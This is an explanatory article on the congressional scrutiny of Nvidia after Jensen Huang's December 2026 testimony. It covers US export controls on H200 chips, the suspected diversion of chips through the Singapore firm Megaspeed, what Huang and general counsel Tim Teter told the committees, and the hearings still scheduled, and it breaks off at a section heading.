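# Prospects for further congressional scrutiny of Nvidia after Jensen Huang's December 2026 testimony

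## How did Nvidia come under congressional investigation?

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. US law restricts foreign sales of the most powerful ones, especially to China. In November 2026, four committees of the US Congress began asking whether Nvidia chips had reached China illegally through Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. They also asked whether Chinese intelligence had gained information or influence through Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang (not a relative). Jensen Huang testified publicly before one of the four, the Senate Banking Committee, on 3 December.

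The relationship connected two existing issues, possible smuggling and the argument over China sales. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Jensen Huang had for years opposed the export controls that Megaspeed may have helped Chinese buyers evade.

### What Nvidia could lawfully sell to China

The case for controlling AI chips is partly military and partly about staying ahead. Chips that train chatbots can also be used in supercomputers, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, contends that Nvidia's products reach China's military (Stan, 2026, *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales*). In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and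 Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on AI chips, later reviewed applications for powerful chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning that sellers could apply but should expect a refusal.

President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. That December, he loosened the export restrictions, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the offer excluded the newer Blackwell chips. Jensen Huang had lobbied for the change for months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

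The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the detailed terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. BIS weighs each license application on its merits, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip's "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

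In return, the exporter must certify that its sales meet several conditions. Its H200 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

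The government collects the payment through customs. Only chips exported from the United States get the more lenient review, and shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Asia therefore have to enter the United States first. The government raised tariffs on semiconductors of the same performance when it changed the licensing policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the detour through the United States as the means of collecting the 25%.

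Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Opponents in and outside Congress wanted to keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that abandoning the Chinese market did the United States a disservice.

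Nvidia had fought for a licensing route to China, but sales through it began slowly and had stopped by the end of November 2026. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, only in August, after Beijing had approved the imports case by case. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. According to Reuters, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.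 Washington had issued further export restrictions the day before her announcement.

### Diversion and remote access

Export licensing covers a declared sale to a declared buyer, but the chips may be diverted afterwards. Suppose that a data centre company in Malaysia, with no Chinese parent, orders 2,000 Nvidia chips for a building outside Kuala Lumpur. The buyer looks sound and the sale is lawful on its face. Some months later, the company sells half the servers to a trader, who ships them to Shenzhen under a vague customs description. This re-export needs its own US licence, which BIS would presume to refuse under the January rule, and the trader does not apply for one. Nvidia's own exposure would depend largely on what its staff knew or had reason to suspect when they took the original order.

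If all 2,000 chips instead stay where they are, the Malaysian company can rent them to a developer in Shenzhen, whose engineers log in over a network and train a model. This is called remote access, and it doesn't require any chip to cross a border. The January rule covers remote access only through licence conditions. A company that wants to sell chips to China must list remote users who are in China or a handful of other countries, or whose ultimate parent is there, and its customer must limit what those users can do. These conditions don't apply to a Malaysian company that rents out chips and never needed such a licence.

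Under the rule, the presumption of denial applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the buyer's data centre is. That makes it hard for a Chinese company to own the building outside Kuala Lumpur, though the US can still grant a licence. ByteDance and Tencent each hold a US-licensed allowance that James puts at up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

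In the Megaspeed case, proof that Chinese engineers had used the company's machines would not by itself show that anyone had smuggled a chip. Three House committee chairmen evidently see remote access as a gap in the law, since they urged Congress to pass four bills, including a Remote Access Security Act, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

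### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys AI chips and rents out their computing power to companies that train models. It was among Nvidia's largest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The fullest official history of the case is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). According to the statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, and in May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales matter because a company can build up a large stock of chips through server makers and resellers without often appearing as Nvidia's customer.

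The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, which tests whether goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as promised. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) had already given a less tidy account, in which Commerce paused its own inquiry because Justice asked it to. It added that no one had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November. The two accounts are compatible, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside. But the pause looks different now that the head of Nvidia turns out to have had a relationship with the head of its customer, Megaspeed. Chuck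 Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, publicly asked whether anyone had told officials not to investigate because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Trump, but offered no evidence that anyone had. The departments wrote that they were breaking their usual silence partly to correct inaccurate reporting.

Ownership is also at issue because of how the rules treat buyers with a Chinese parent. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence. BIS recorded "7Road International" as another name for both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that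 one of the other firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, but this account comes from a trade news site and deserves some caution.

The listing cuts the seven companies off almost completely from American technology, because they now need a licence for every item under US export rules and BIS will review applications with a presumption of refusal. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were, or might become, involved in diversion. But as Bot Mutiny pointed out, the agency did not assert that any diversion had taken place.

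Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was still in talks with Washington and was conducting its own investigation into whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Wong said Singaporean officers had earlier taken Alice Huang in for questioning and released her because there was no basis to prosecute. Her release does not clear her of the American suspicions, since Singapore's investigators were applying Singapore's laws.

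Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count would be good evidence if an outsider could check it against Nvidia's sales records, but it would not show who had been renting the machines.

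The dates of the government's actions, the sales ban, the site visit and the blacklisting are on record. The claims that chips went from Megaspeed to China and that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence remain unproven. US officials reportedly believe the claim about Alice Huang, Jensen Huang disputes it, and China has denied involvement.

### From June to the end of November 2026

Congress had tried to question Jensen Huang before any of this became public. The sequence ran as follows.

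- 4 June: Warren invited him to a public hearing on AI a week later. Her letter, on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), offered him the chance to set out Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China.
- 8 June: Warren announced that he had declined. He had offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, Stan reported. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026), she replied that a man with time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, could find time for Congress.
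- Early November: news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang and that the US government believed she had spied for China. The chairmen of three House committees wrote to ask him for a joint closed-door briefing, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*.
- 8 November: he admitted to an affair. Nvidia's board hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, to lead a review.
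- 10 November: Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, threatened a subpoena, a legal order to testify, if no answer came by the next day, as ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) recorded.
- 12 November: Jensen Huang resigned and Kress took over. That evening the three House chairmen wrote again, now asking for a transcribed interview (closed-door questioning that a committee records word for word) on 1 December. They asked the same of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for 2 December, and Mast called Kessler to a hearing on 3 December.
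- 12 to 13 November: Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called Jensen Huang to a public hearing on 3 December and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to another on 10 December. His letters went out late on the 12th and the committee publicised them on the 13th. If either man stayed away, Scott wrote, the committee would consider subpoenas, according to Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*.
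- 18 November: both had agreed to appear, Scott said, as Stanciuc (2026), in *'We want to know why'*, reported.
- 23 November: Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, under pressure from Trump. Commerce posted Megaspeed's blacklisting hours later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

In June, the minority party invited Jensen Huang to discuss policy, and he could decline with few consequences. By mid-November, the requests were coming from Republican chairmen and were backed by subpoenas, and the subject had widened to include espionage. His resignation did not slow the requests. The House chairmen sent their second letter on the day he left, addressing him as the former chief executive. He returned eleven days later, so he would answer as the current one.

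### The four committees

The Senate Banking Committee has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because it oversees export controls in the Senate. Scott, a South Carolina Republican, cited that jurisdiction in his letter, including over Nvidia's own exports. Warren is the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee is as interested in the Commerce Department as in Nvidia, and members of both parties share that interest. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, alleged that Lutnick had defied an instruction from Trump to keep high-end chips out of Chinese hands. Warren alleged that Lutnick and Kessler had left loopholes open and demanded that they explain why.

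The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls. Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs it, and Gregory Meeks of New York is the ranking member. Because export controls are under his committee's jurisdiction, Mast alone made the request for Kessler, while all three House chairmen signed the requests to Jensen Huang and Teter. The Intelligence Committee oversees the spy agencies and can take classified evidence, so it is the natural place to examine what the government knows about Alice Huang. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, chairs it, and Jim Himes of Connecticut is the ranking member. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, put Meeks and Himes in charge of his party's effort and asked for a classified briefing for members.

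The fourth panel is the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, commonly called the Select Committee on China. It investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the House floor. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, explained most plainly why a personal relationship concerned Congress. He told reporters that he wanted to know how far Chinese intelligence had shaped Jensen Huang's thinking, how far that thinking had shaped national security policy, and whether chips had been diverted. He also noted that Huang had been among the strongest opponents of export controls, and said the affair gave reason to see that debate differently.

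Jensen Huang's lobbying is poor evidence that anyone in Beijing had influenced him, because he had an obvious commercial motive to sell to China and had been arguing for such sales for years. Evidence about what he told Alice Huang, or about any favour Megaspeed received from Nvidia, would be much stronger, but only witnesses and company records could supply it.

Support for an inquiry went beyond the four panels. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, backed a Senate investigation but warned against making assumptions about how close Jensen Huang was to Trump. On 12 November, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee opened a separate inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

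## What did the questioning of 1 to 3 December leave unresolved?

Members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for about 24 hours over three days. They got an admission that someone is smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and an account of how Teter asked US officials about their investigation of Megaspeed. They did not get proof that Megaspeed sent chips to China, or that Alice Huang obtained any of Nvidia's secrets.

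The chairmen and ranking members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China interviewed Jensen Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and Teter for about nine on 2 December, under oath and behind closed doors. The Senate Banking Committee then questioned Jensen Huang in public for three hours on 3 December.

House chairmen Mast and Moolenaar released the transcript of Jensen Huang's interview on 4 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists a dozen passages from it by page and line. The chairmen chose those passages and wrote the captions, and both had criticised Huang on the night of the interview. Mast accused him of "willful blindness", and Moolenaar said the session had badly damaged his credibility on national security. Their captions are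 useful for finding the important exchanges but less reliable as summaries of them.

Teter's transcript followed on 7 December, with the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). A caption in the release refers to a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" to acquire Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020. China's competition regulator attached conditions when it approved the purchase, as it does with some foreign mergers, so the agreement may be less sinister than the caption suggests.

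### Whether chips reached China

On 1 December, according to the chairmen, Jensen Huang would not repeat his past denials of AI chip smuggling, and after several follow-up questions he accepted that there was evidence of it (pages 14 to 16 of the transcript). Two days later he was blunter, telling senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled," meaning computers with Nvidia chips (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*).

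His prepared text for the same hearing was more guarded. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that he believed Nvidia had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. This statement is compatible with what he said aloud because it is so narrow. It covers only sales by Nvidia, and companies such as Megaspeed usually buy finished computers from server makers. It also depends on what Nvidia believed, so it would still be true if a customer sent its chips on to Shenzhen, as long as nobody at Nvidia had expected it.

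Elsewhere in the written statement, Huang assumed that smuggling was occurring. He described Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia had built to help detect and prevent it, and wrote that he had come to recognise that no company could stop it alone. At the hearing he added that computers containing Nvidia's chips were currently being smuggled.

He wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," but did not write that he still held this view. He added that he had since seen media reports that raised more questions, and that he wanted to get to the bottom of them.

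Some of those reports drew on Megaspeed's own records. They show $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The records also show $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The GB300 is a Blackwell product, so the H200 arrangement with China doesn't cover it.

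The deposits are good evidence that a Chinese company paid for some of Megaspeed's growth, but they don't show where the servers went. Alibaba's unit might have been reserving computing time in Malaysia, which would be remote access and possibly lawful, or it might have been paying for servers delivered to China. House members asked Jensen Huang about computing as well as shipments. According to the chairmen's caption, he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips (pages 212 to 213).

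Huang's defence on the smuggling question is fairly strong. He insisted that Nvidia had complied with all US export control laws and had not knowingly diverted chips, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He also told the House that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence for the smuggling claims. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) quotes him as saying that the route from chip to data centre had "too many points of leakages".

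A chipmaker loses track of its product once a server maker has installed it and a reseller has sold the machine. Even the US government, which has investigative powers that Nvidia lacks, alleged only a risk of diversion when it blacklisted Megaspeed after two years of looking into the company. But this defence works only if Nvidia did not know, or have reason to suspect, where the machines were going.

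### What Nvidia knew and when

Accounts differ on when Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments date the decision to June 2025. Jensen Huang told senators that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had added Megaspeed to the no-sell list in July 2025. Teter testified that he had directed the block in October 2025, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority.

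The dates may describe separate steps, such as a hold on new orders followed by a wider block that included Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. If not, at least one of them is wrong. The timing matters because Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so a block in October would mean that Nvidia left the account open for about five months after learning of the government's interest. Suspicion had also reached Congress by 13 October 2025, when the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Megaspeed was "yet another case of diversion" through shell companies and subsidiaries.

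Jensen Huang's account of why Nvidia acted changed within the week. On 1 December he told the House that he had learned of the no-sell decision only afterwards and did not know the reason for it. On 3 December he told senators that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes during a site visit. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, pointed out that Huang had been unable to answer the same question two days earlier. Huang replied that he had found out only since then.

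Someone plausibly briefed him between the two sessions, since he must have expected the question again. His answer on Tuesday about the site visits is a harder problem. The visits may have found no evidence of smuggling, since unopened boxes don't prove it. But Megaspeed had not let Nvidia's staff see everything, and a House member who heard only the first answer would have had too much confidence in the inspections.

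The 2025 block may also have had little effect. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after it, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Teter testified that Nvidia had blocked sales to companies in Alice Huang's network since November 2026, but indicated that it may not have told the server makers that supply customers in Southeast Asia. If Nvidia handled the 2025 block the same way, Megaspeed could have kept buying finished servers from companies that didn't know about the block.

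Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be located. The House Republicans presented this as evidence of weak standards. Fifty chips would not fill one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and in a large data centre a gap of that size could be a clerical error. But a smuggler who moved chips in small lots would pass such a test.

Teter's most damaging evidence concerned a 2025 meeting that he said he had learned about from an email. He said Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, had discussed the Singaporean government's investigation into Alice Huang. Teter understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days. Soon afterwards he raised Nvidia's "strange issue" with Kessler,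 the head of BIS, who referred him to the agency's enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

House members asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to do this as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility". The day before, Jensen Huang had told them that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details (pages 42 to 43).

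There may be an innocent explanation. A supplier whose large customer is under investigation has its own reasons to ask what the problem is, and its lawyer is the right person to ask. But Alice Huang was in the room, and she was the subject of the inquiry.

In November the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). According to the House Republicans' summary of his testimony, Teter asked for information and BIS refused to give it, which gives little support to the idea that he caused the halt. Commerce says the Justice Department asked it to pause, which would fit the same sequence of events.

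### What Alice Huang could have learned

Jensen Huang wrote that he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information" to Alice Huang. His statement covers what he chose to tell her but not what she might have taken or picked up.

In the House, questioners asked whether she had ever had unmonitored access to his devices. "I do not believe so," he said. When pressed, he said he believed he had fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices in Shanghai in 2024 (pages 34 to 35). The chairmen's caption, that she "could have had access" to them, is fair because she had an opportunity, but there is no public evidence that she used it. When asked about the chief executive's habit of taking personal devices to China, Teter said he didn't know "what Jensen was thinking".

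Examining the devices might show whether anyone had tampered with them. But Jensen Huang also testified that he routinely deleted his messages (page 73), so investigators may need other people's phones and Nvidia's servers to learn what he and Alice Huang wrote to each other.

Jensen Huang gave senators dates for the relationship for the first time, from late 2024 to early 2026, so it continued after Nvidia cut off her company, whichever of the three cutoff dates is correct. Several points favour him on the espionage question. He told the House that it "never crossed my mind" that she was a Chinese agent, and he wrote that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning that a foreign service may be targeting someone. If officials already suspected her and knew that she was meeting the head of Nvidia, failing to warn him was partly their mistake. He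 also testified that she had never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to persuade Trump to allow H200 or Blackwell sales to China, and that he had never asked her or her husband for introductions to Chinese officials. All of this rests on his word alone, though Alice Huang or Nvidia's records could contradict it.

Huang's answers about disclosure were weaker. The chairmen say that in the House he could not recall whether he held an active US security clearance (page 30) or had reported the relationship to the government (pages 32 to 33). In the Senate, Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said that his clearance obliged him to report close and continuing foreign contacts, especially romantic ones. He replied that his attorneys, whom he did not name, had advised him not to disclose the relationship.

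If lawyers gave that advice during the affair, he was already treating the relationship as a legal problem, which is hard to reconcile with his House testimony that he never felt it could be a national security risk. If they gave it in the autumn of 2026, when reporters were already asking questions, it was ordinary defensive advice and does not help explain the previous two years.

The chairmen also highlighted Huang's failure to recall whether he had known that Chinese intelligence services were interested in Nvidia's chips (pages 20 to 21). In his written statement, which became public the next day, he acknowledged that China wanted the most advanced AI chips, as all the major powers did. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a government can want chips without using spies to get them. But it is odd that someone who had run Nvidia for 33 years couldn't recall whether he had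 known of the intelligence services' interest.

### The draft conditions for H200 sales

Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Teter had testified that Nvidia shared draft export rules with Chinese customers. The House Republicans' summary broadly supports Kim's account but adds that Teter was helping the US official in charge.

According to Teter, around early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China. To help Kessler, Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then presented it on a call between US government agencies.

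In their heading for this, the House Republicans claimed that "Chinese Military Companies" had helped write the conditions. They gave no example of an edit that BIS accepted, so it isn't clear that the companies changed anything. "Draft export rules" may also be too broad a description, because the conditions could have been either part of BIS's January rule or terms for individual licences under it.

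Regulators do ask companies whether proposed terms are workable, and Alibaba and ByteDance would have had to comply with these. If Kessler wanted their views, he could reasonably have seen Nvidia as the quickest way to get them. The objection is that the conditions were meant to restrain the buyers, and an American company then argued the buyers' case inside the US government. That objection applies to Kessler at least as much as to Teter. Jensen Huang's written statement doesn't mention the episode. The closest he came was to write that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

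Teter gave weaker answers about middlemen. He confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to facilitate H200 purchases. Members cited reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, and Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It clearly matters under the January rule, because the government agreed to let approved buyers have H200s, and chips sold to an internet company could still end up with the Chinese military.

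Teter also described Nvidia resisting the administration. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that, before the H200 arrangement, officials had expected Nvidia to pay the government 15% of its revenue from sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip. Teter said he had refused because there was "no regulation, no statute" behind the demand, and that Nvidia never paid it on the few chips it shipped.

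House Democrats wanted to know about Nvidia's other dealings with the White House. Meeks raised the company's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom, which came a month before the president allowed H200 sales. Jensen Huang said the two were unrelated. He could not recall whether his deleted messages included any to Trump, but he remembered a phone call from Vice President JD Vance before Nvidia reinstated him. He said Vance had offered to have the administration reassure the board that Huang's return posed no national security risk and that Huang had done nothing unlawful. The Justice Department's investigation of Megaspeed was still open.

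### Whether Teter contradicted Huang

After Teter's interview, Mast told reporters that the lawyer had "absolutely" contradicted Jensen Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). According to a committee summary, the two men's testimony also appeared to conflict on multiple issues (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). Meeks was more specific than Mast, though his examples vary in strength.

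The clearest conflict is over who ran export compliance. According to Meeks, Jensen Huang testified that Teter was in charge of it. Teter said it "really wasn't him" and described a group of about 52 people, but did not make clear who reported to whom. Meeks concluded that nobody had really been in charge. Nvidia's board had announced on 17 November that it was looking for a chief compliance officer, which suggests that no executive had held the job full time.

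Both witnesses had a motive to place responsibility for compliance failures elsewhere, Jensen Huang with Teter, his lawyer, and Teter with a large group. Teter also admitted to "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. Still, it may be that neither man was lying, since in a company whose chief executive has 60 direct reports, each could sincerely have thought that compliance was someone else's job.

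Meeks's other example was a job request. He said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a government relations post at Nvidia during Trump's trip to China, and that Jensen Huang told Teter about it. Meeks found it "incredible" that Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned this the day before. In the Republican summary of the same testimony, she instead approached a group of Nvidia employees in May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, and did not get the job. In both versions, she sought influence at Nvidia months after the date Jensen Huang gave for the end of the affair. But his not mentioning the request contradicts Teter's testimony only if someone had asked him a question that called for it.

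The July and October dates for the Megaspeed block also appear to conflict, but Jensen Huang gave the July date on 3 December, after Mast had made his claim. The chairmen later highlighted a passage in which Teter described telling Jensen Huang about the block, which is consistent with Jensen Huang having learned of it afterwards. If Teter explained the decision at the time, that would undermine Jensen Huang's claim that he discovered the reason only in December. The word "absolutely" fits the dispute over compliance but is too strong for the rest.

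### The accusation that he lied

Warren opened her questioning of Jensen Huang's record by saying that he had "repeatedly lied to the American people, lied to his investors" and perhaps lied to regulators, to justify his chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some other lawmakers were just as blunt, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

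The charge rests largely on the gap between his past denials of smuggling and his admission on 3 December. The gap proves he was wrong, but to show that he lied, the senators would need evidence that he already believed the smuggling was happening when he denied it. Nvidia had some warning signs in 2025, including the Commerce request, the unopened boxes and its own decision to cut off Megaspeed, but it is unclear how many of them reached him. He says very few did, and PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported his admission as something he "now believes". His earlier denials were also public remarks, so only what he told Congress in December raises the question of perjury.

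He did hide the affair. Forlini reported that he had lied to colleagues about it. A senator also brought up a statement about his dealings with Alice Huang, which an Nvidia spokesman gave the New York Times on 29 October, ten days before he admitted the relationship. This calls for more caution about his uncorroborated answers, but it is weak evidence about chips, because people who conceal affairs usually have reasons unrelated to export controls.

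By the chairmen's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in the House, or about 22 times an hour in total. One questioner asked whether he had a memory disorder. In the Senate, he used similar phrases more than 50 times, or about 17 times an hour. The totals mean less than they appear to because they don't show how many questions he faced or how often members repeated one. A witness under oath is also right not to guess, and no chief executive knows the details of every account.

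The subjects he could not remember are more of a problem than the number of times he could not remember. They included whether he held a security clearance, whether he had told the government about Alice Huang, and what he had said to his own lawyer about Megaspeed. He also claimed to lack basic knowledge of Megaspeed, according to the chairmen (pages 16 to 19), although it was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region and he had an intimate relationship with one of its executives.

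## What have the committees said they will do next?

In *Jensen Huang Had a Brutal Hearing. It May Only Be the Beginning*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME on 4 December that more congressional scrutiny could follow Huang's Senate testimony. By that night, the committees had scheduled two more hearings. The House Intelligence Committee is due to question Huang in a classified session on 10 December, and the Senate Banking Committee is due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in public on 17 December.

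The other steps are less certain. The Banking Committee has approved a subpoena for Lutnick that it may never need, and several of the demands on Nvidia are not backed by a vote.

| Step | Who wants it | Stage on 7 December | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified hearing with Jensen Huang | House Intelligence Committee | Scheduled | 10 December |
| Public hearing with Lutnick | Senate Banking Committee | Scheduled | 17 December |
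| Subpoena for Lutnick | Senate Banking Committee | Authorised, if he fails to appear | None |
| Preservation of Nvidia's records | Tim Scott, Banking chairman | Requested | 10 December deadline |
| Information on Nvidia's Singapore sales and taxes | Senior Democrats on Senate Finance and Banking | Requested | None public |
| Testimony from Nvidia's directors | Scott and Elizabeth Warren | Suggested | None |
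| Testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | Scott | Suggested | None |

### Lutnick's changing commitments

Lutnick's department includes BIS, so he is accountable for the H200 licences and the handling of Megaspeed. In November he agreed to testify at a public hearing on 10 December. On 1 December, the day of Huang's House interview, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters that Lutnick was no longer willing to appear. Kennedy called the decision "a huge mistake" and said he would vote for a subpoena, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

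Scott said he still expected Lutnick to testify and was "prepared to compel him to do so" (ABC News, *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance*, 2026). Lutnick's withdrawal threatened to strain his relations with Republicans and with others in the administration, according to Bragg's *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (2026).

Lutnick had refused to testify, but within hours of the end of Huang's interview, a White House official said that he would (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*, 2026). The initial plan was for a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December, which Lutnick welcomed as a way of "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*, 2026).

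Later on 2 December he agreed to appear in public on the same date. He wrote on X, "You guys want a public hearing? I have nothing to hide" (The Economist, quoted in Shalev, 2026, *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*).

The change of format makes sustained questioning harder. Senators in a public hearing usually get about five minutes each, whereas members and staff in a transcribed interview can pursue one subject for hours, as the House did with Huang and Teter. But the public will hear Lutnick's answers directly instead of relying on a chairman's captions.

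### What the conditional subpoena allows

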